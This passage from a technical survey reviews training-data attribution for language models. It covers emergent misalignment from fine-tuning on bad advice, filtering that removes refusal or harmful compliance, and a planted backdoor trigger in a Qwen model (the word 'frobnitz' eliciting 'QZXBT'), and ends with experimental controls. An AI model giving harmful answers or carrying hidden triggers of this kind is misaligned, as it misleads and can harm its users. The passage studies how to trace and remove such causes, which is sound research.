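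Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, return to fixed strings for the same reason. They score each sampled solution by how well its training gradient agrees with the gradient of human-preferred solutions, including their reasoning, and discard those with negative scores. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised exact-match accuracy by 3 to 13 points over standard PPO. This suggests that fixed strings can be good targets for selecting data when they contain the reasoning a researcher wants. But human solutions also reflect their writers' style, and the experiments with DRIFT suggest that style can account for much of the gradient. Scoring the same sampled solutions against both the human texts and the probability of a correct answer would show how much of the benefit comes from each.

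## Removing data, and planting a known cause

A language-model judge can replace an answer checker, and the attribution library Bergson already supports this, but that doesn't guarantee that the resulting scores identify the data responsible for a behaviour. To test whether they do, some researchers remove the high-scoring examples and retrain the model, while others plant a cause in the training data and check whether attribution finds it.

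### Attribution from judged samples

Quirke and colleagues describe Bergson's procedure for behaviours that people can recognise but cannot write down as one target text. It works like the sampling estimate of $\nabla P$, but uses graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The researcher writes a prompt likely to elicit the behaviour and samples several completions. A language model scores each completion by how strongly it shows the behaviour, and Bergson uses the Dr. GRPO loss to turn the scores into a measurement gradient.

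To attribute a class probability, the researcher only has to change the judge's task. The judge receives the question about Australia's capital, the reference answer and a sampled answer, and returns 1 if the two answers mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. The measurement gradient then equals the estimate $\hat g$ of $\nabla P$ up to a constant factor. The prompt must be the one under study, because the class probability is different under a prompt designed to elicit "Canberra".

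Bergson drops any completion that has no score, which can change the target. For example, consider the model that answers Canberra, Sydney and "I don't know" with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the judge returns no verdict on "I don't know", the measurement only compares the two cities. The page of quiz answers that makes "I don't know" less likely then scores zero, although it raises the log class probability of Canberra by 0.2. The researcher should score such answers 0 instead of leaving them blank.

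### Filtering bad advice

The main test of this procedure is on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong career advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*, Jaburi and colleagues used Bergson's judged samples to find the training examples responsible. Quirke and colleagues report that filtering out those examples reduced misalignment about as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful text.

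In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report a larger version of the experiment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, one topic at a time. They asked it 44 questions, such as how to treat a hangover and what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled ten answers to each question, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They weighted the gradients by each answer's score minus the average for its question.

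To test the influence scores, they removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained the model 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth, varying the initial adapter weights and the data order. The table gives the approximate share of answers that scored below 3 after training on career advice.

| Fifth of the data left out | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
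| Least influential | 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The influence scores therefore contain information that WildGuard's do not. However, every example in this data set was bad advice, so WildGuard could only distinguish degrees of harm. A second experiment made WildGuard's task easier by mixing equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest. Some harmful examples evidently contribute much more to misalignment than others, and a classifier that only recognises harm doesn't identify which ones.

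The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, misalignment was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential group and about 20 points lower for the least influential, with a fairly steady trend in between.

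It is less clear what the influential examples have in common. One of the highest-ranked was advice to a digital strategist to avoid courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the lowest-ranked was advice to a software engineer with 14 years of experience to take a beginners' course. A language model's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by those ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. The least influential examples also taught the narrow task less well. A model trained only on the bottom fifth gave bad advice on the original topic just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full data set. So part of the ranking reflects how well an example teaches bad advice in general.

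The target in these experiments was the average alignment score over 44 questions, which is broader than the probability of one meaning. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no verdicts would turn the target into a sum of class probabilities, but would discard information. If a question rarely gets a misaligned answer, its ten samples would often include none, and the question would contribute nothing. Graded scores would still vary across those samples, though differences between acceptable answers may have little to do with misalignment.

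Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the data, including training loss and text length, which predicted little. Their results show that attribution from judged samples can work, but not that it works better than measuring influence on one fixed misaligned answer, which they didn't do.

### When removal does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee's July 2026 post, *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, describes an attempt to remove behaviours that an ordinary chatbot acquires. They started with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had finished pretraining and mid-training, a further stage rich in mathematics, code and instruction-following. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that OLMo's developers used to turn the model into an assistant.

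The study covered seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, a language-model judge that read each example, and two kinds of method based on the model's internal activations. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and had a model grade its answers to 100 questions.

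For most behaviours, no method reliably beat removing the same number of random examples. Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not make the model any less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Refusal was the exception. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems did not learn to refuse, but adding the examples that the judge or an activation probe had ranked in the top 25% for refusal restored the behaviour.

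To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. This data also causes emergent misalignment, and they knew which half was harmful. They then used each method to remove 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Share of harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
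| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Similarity of activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| Activation probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

The gap between EK-FAC and random removal is 1.8 percentage points. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. The activation-similarity method removed slightly fewer harmful examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that harmful examples contribute unequally, although in their experiments EK-FAC was good at finding the important ones.

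The two experiments probably used different targets, but they also differed in their data, their models and the fraction of examples removed, so we can't tell whether the choice of target caused the difference. Rosser and Lee describe their EK-FAC target only as a set of queries, without specifying which completions it measured. It was probably the log-probability of fixed completions, because they used the library Kronfluence, which Quirke and colleagues list as having no support for judged samples.

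Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures on ordinary behaviours. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviour through small effects spread over all the data. Or the model may already associate the behaviour with being an assistant, so that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data brings it out.

Several results favour the second explanation. Training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems produced most of the behaviours. Starting the original model's reasoning with "Okay" moved it towards the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours closed the whole gap. In another test, the original model continued a developer-trained assistant's response that had been cut off just before the behaviour appeared. It showed most of the behaviours, with refusal and validating feelings as the main exceptions. Since filtering did not remove the validation of feelings either, the first explanation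 may apply there. When the filtering was repeated for two behaviours on a model without mid-training, removing 10% of the data worked somewhat better for validating feelings, but the effect was still small.

Under either explanation, removal can fail even if the influence scores are accurate. If every example contributes equally, no ranking can beat a random one. If 2,000 of the 25,000 examples are enough to bring out the assistant, removing any 6,250 leaves far more than enough. The ten thousand pages that all name Canberra pose the same problem, and measuring class probability instead of the probability of one string would not solve it.

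Filtering can still work on behaviours that fine-tuning specifically teaches. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers taught an OLMo 2 model to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples flagged by a probe and retraining significantly reduced this compliance. This result agrees with Rosser and Lee's one clear success, which also concerned refusal.

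### Rewriting the same examples

Removal may also fail because of what the influential examples teach. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC influence to rank the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. They did the same to random examples, and kept the data in the same order in every run.

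When Luo and colleagues deleted influential examples or doubled their weight, the effects were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction, and a range of other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the examples' responses had large effects. Replacing the responses with statements that the question could not be answered made the models decline to answer more often, and replacing them with attempts at an answer made the models decline less often. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

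A repeat of the experiment tested safety refusals on the largest model. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified data gave 0.841. Examples are "helpful" if the influence scores predict that they will encourage refusal, and "harmful" if the scores predict that they will discourage it.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
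|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the responses as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the responses to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting examples from either end of the ranking gave the same score, and doubling their weight had the opposite of the predicted effect. Rewriting the helpful examples to oppose refusal halved the score. The advantage over random examples did not hold on another set of harmful requests, where the same change gave 0.334 for helpful examples and 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting helpful examples as refusals also lowered the model's score on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, from 0.516 to 0.252.

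Removing an influential example can change the measurement very little, because it takes away only the effect of the original response. Suppose that response raises the measurement by 0.01, and a rewritten response would lower it by 0.20. Deletion then changes the measurement by −0.01, while rewriting changes it by −0.21. Many of the influential examples contained questions that could not be answered, but their responses answered anyway. One question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compared them. Because the instruction in such an example is relevant, changing the response can teach the model a lot.

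The success of rewriting shows that the influence ranking is useful for choosing which examples to change, but not that the scores were accurate. As Luo and colleagues point out, an influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, whereas rewriting gives the example a new gradient. The scores' predictions about deleting or reweighting examples mostly failed.

A mismatch between the target and the evaluation may have contributed to these failures. The influence scores measured the average log-likelihood of fixed responses, such as one beginning "I cannot provide a reliable answer", while the evaluation counted any response that declined to answer. If a training example made the model more likely to say "I don't know" but less likely to use the target sentence, its influence score would have the wrong sign for the evaluation. Luo and colleagues did not test this, but could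 easily do so by repeating the deletions with influence on the class of all responses that decline. Averaging over 300 target questions may have cancelled some of the errors from individual wordings.

### Removing tokens instead of whole examples

Removing a whole example also removes text that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Quirke and colleagues avoided this by using MAGIC to compute each token's influence on a biosecurity test. They had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from biosecurity texts. Filtering out the most influential 10% of tokens and retraining raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This success combined the most accurate attribution method with a fixed-string measurement, the loss on multiple-choice answers.

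Token filtering also reduced emergent misalignment. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token of bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability, then fine-tuned again without training on the highest-scoring tokens. Misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while leaving out an equal number of random tokens had no effect. In Llama, the high-scoring tokens tended to express unjustified certainty rather than medical content. This is similar to Paulo and colleagues' finding that overconfident examples had more influence.

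This method identifies only what fine-tuning changed most, without measuring misalignment. That was enough here because the whole data set consisted of bad advice. In a mixed data set, the tokens that changed most could belong to any behaviour, and finding the relevant ones would require a measure of the target behaviour.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports the same contrast for traits that a model picks up from data with no visible connection to them. Filtering tokens worked much better than filtering whole samples, and EK-FAC came close to a strong baseline. Reading the text doesn't help a language-model judge in such cases, so attribution has an advantage over the judge here, which it lacked in the financial-advice test.

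### A planted trigger

In removal experiments on natural data, nobody knows in advance which examples caused the behaviour. Nautiyal therefore planted a cause, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". Ten supervised examples first introduced the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses received a large bonus reward if they contained "QZXBT". Attribution was supposed to find the rewarded responses.

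These responses probably strengthened the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus continued throughout training, Nautiyal removed the rewarded responses and retrained. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 for three random seeds. Removing the same number of other responses made no difference for any seed. But Nautiyal did not run this check on the main setup, and measured each share on only 20 prompts.

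The main experiment tested each attribution method at two levels. In the first test, the method ranked the responses using one gradient per training step and was scored by the fraction of its top-ranked responses that had received the bonus. In the second, it had to distinguish responses containing "QZXBT" from the others in the same group of four. The table gives AUROC for the second test, after a statistical correction for each response's fluency.

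| Test and method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps: best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Training steps: gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Training steps: chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Responses: similarity to target gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Responses: gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

On training steps, the targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, which GRPO needs in order to learn, so gradients were larger in exactly the steps that contained the planted cause. When Nautiyal compared only the early steps that had nonzero gradients, every method was within about 0.03 of chance. No method could have done much better, because all the responses in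 a step shared one gradient.

Computing a separate gradient for each response removed that limit but introduced another confound. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses to the trigger contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model and had a low probability. A fluency score, the average log-probability of the tokens, therefore identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradient methods. For seed 2, fluency had an AUROC of 0.724 before any correction, compared with 0.669 for similarity to the target.

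After the correction for fluency, similarity to the target did better than gradient size for seed 1 and worse for the other two seeds. Nautiyal had decided in advance that success required similarity to beat both chance and gradient size, with a sufficiently narrow confidence interval, and no seed met this standard.

Drawing new responses from the same model could also change the conclusion. For seed 1, the AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. For seed 0, it fell from 0.486 to 0.446. With seed 2 included, the five draws from three models ranged from 0.446 to 0.629. A confidence interval computed from a single draw does not account for this variation.

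The clearest positive result was that a target worked better when it came from text the model had written itself. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger word in the model's responses with the gradient of "QZXBT" at places where the model had written it, and with its gradient when the experimenter put it at the start of a reply. Across the three seeds, the cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 for the first target and −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 for the second. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the first comparison involves the same word in similar contexts. Still, the artificial target was useless for two seeds and pointed the wrong way for the third.

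This supports sampling answers from the model over writing them, since a sampled answer has the behaviour where the model would naturally produce it. Similarly, DRIFT, which selected mathematics data by influence on sampled solutions, worked better with the model's own answers.

Nautiyal also suggests attributing only the few tokens that carry the behaviour, because the other tokens in a long response obscure their signal. For a class probability, this would reduce the noise but change the quantity being attributed. Whether the model names Canberra depends partly on earlier tokens, such as an opening "I'm not sure". The gradients of these earlier tokens are part of $\nabla P$, so leaving them out would miss documents that make the model more likely to answer.

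The probability that a response contains "QZXBT" is a class probability, and a program can classify each response perfectly by matching the string. The experiment therefore tests the problems of sampling and choosing a target without errors of semantic judgement. It does not test the full score-function estimate, because its target was the gradient of the trigger word rather than a weighted average over responses with and without that word. For a behaviour that can be worded in many ways, the judge's errors would add to the difficulties Nautiyal found.

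### Controls for a class-probability study

**Gradient size** should be the first baseline. A researcher can rank the documents by the size of their training gradients, without using the measurement gradient, and check whether the class-probability ranking does better. A stricter baseline keeps the sampled answers but shuffles the judge's verdicts among them, which preserves the number of hits but removes any systematic connection to the meaning. If the same documents still rank highest, the meaning played no part in finding them. Average log-probability under the model is a similar baseline for fluency.

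**Fresh draws** of answers show how much a ranking depends on the particular answers sampled. The researcher should sample several times from the same model, compute a new ranking each time, and report the spread. The researcher must also use new answers to measure the effect of removing documents and, in a study that pools many prompts, should reserve some prompts for this final measurement. Paulo and colleagues obtained similar results when they computed influence from half of their questions and evaluated on all of them.

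**Several seeds** are necessary for both the attribution and the retraining. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, influence scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so even a method that perfectly reproduced one seed's ranking would not exactly match another's. Retrained models can vary much more. In the planted-trigger experiment, the final rate of the behaviour was 1.00, 0.40 and 0.70 for the three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.30. At that level of variation, an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.10 would require about 140 retrained models per condition, compared with about 4 if the standard deviation were 0.05.

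Pairing the runs can reduce this number, because two models with the same starting parameters and data order tend to vary together. Bergson supports pairing by setting the loss weight of a removed example to zero, which leaves the order and composition of every batch unchanged.

**Random removal** separates the effect of choosing documents well from the effect of having less data. In the financial-advice test, EK-FAC filtering reduced misalignment by 6.6 percentage points compared with no removal, and random filtering reduced it by 4.8. The random documents should match the selected ones in length and format, since differences in those properties could also affect the result. It also helps to check that some removal can change the behaviour. If the class probability stays at 0.9 after every document about Canberra is removed, the experiment can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

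To test whether the class probability is a better target than one string, a study also needs a **fixed-string ranking** from the same model and attribution method. The string can be one of the sampled hits. Retraining the model twice, each time without the top documents from one of the two rankings, and comparing the class probability of the retrained models would isolate the effect of the target.

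Planting a known cause could make this comparison clearer. The experimenter could invent a country and add documents that state its capital in various wordings, and others that only teach the model to begin answers with "It's". A ranking based on the string "It's" followed by the capital's name should favour both kinds of document, but a ranking based on class probability should favour the ones that state the fact.
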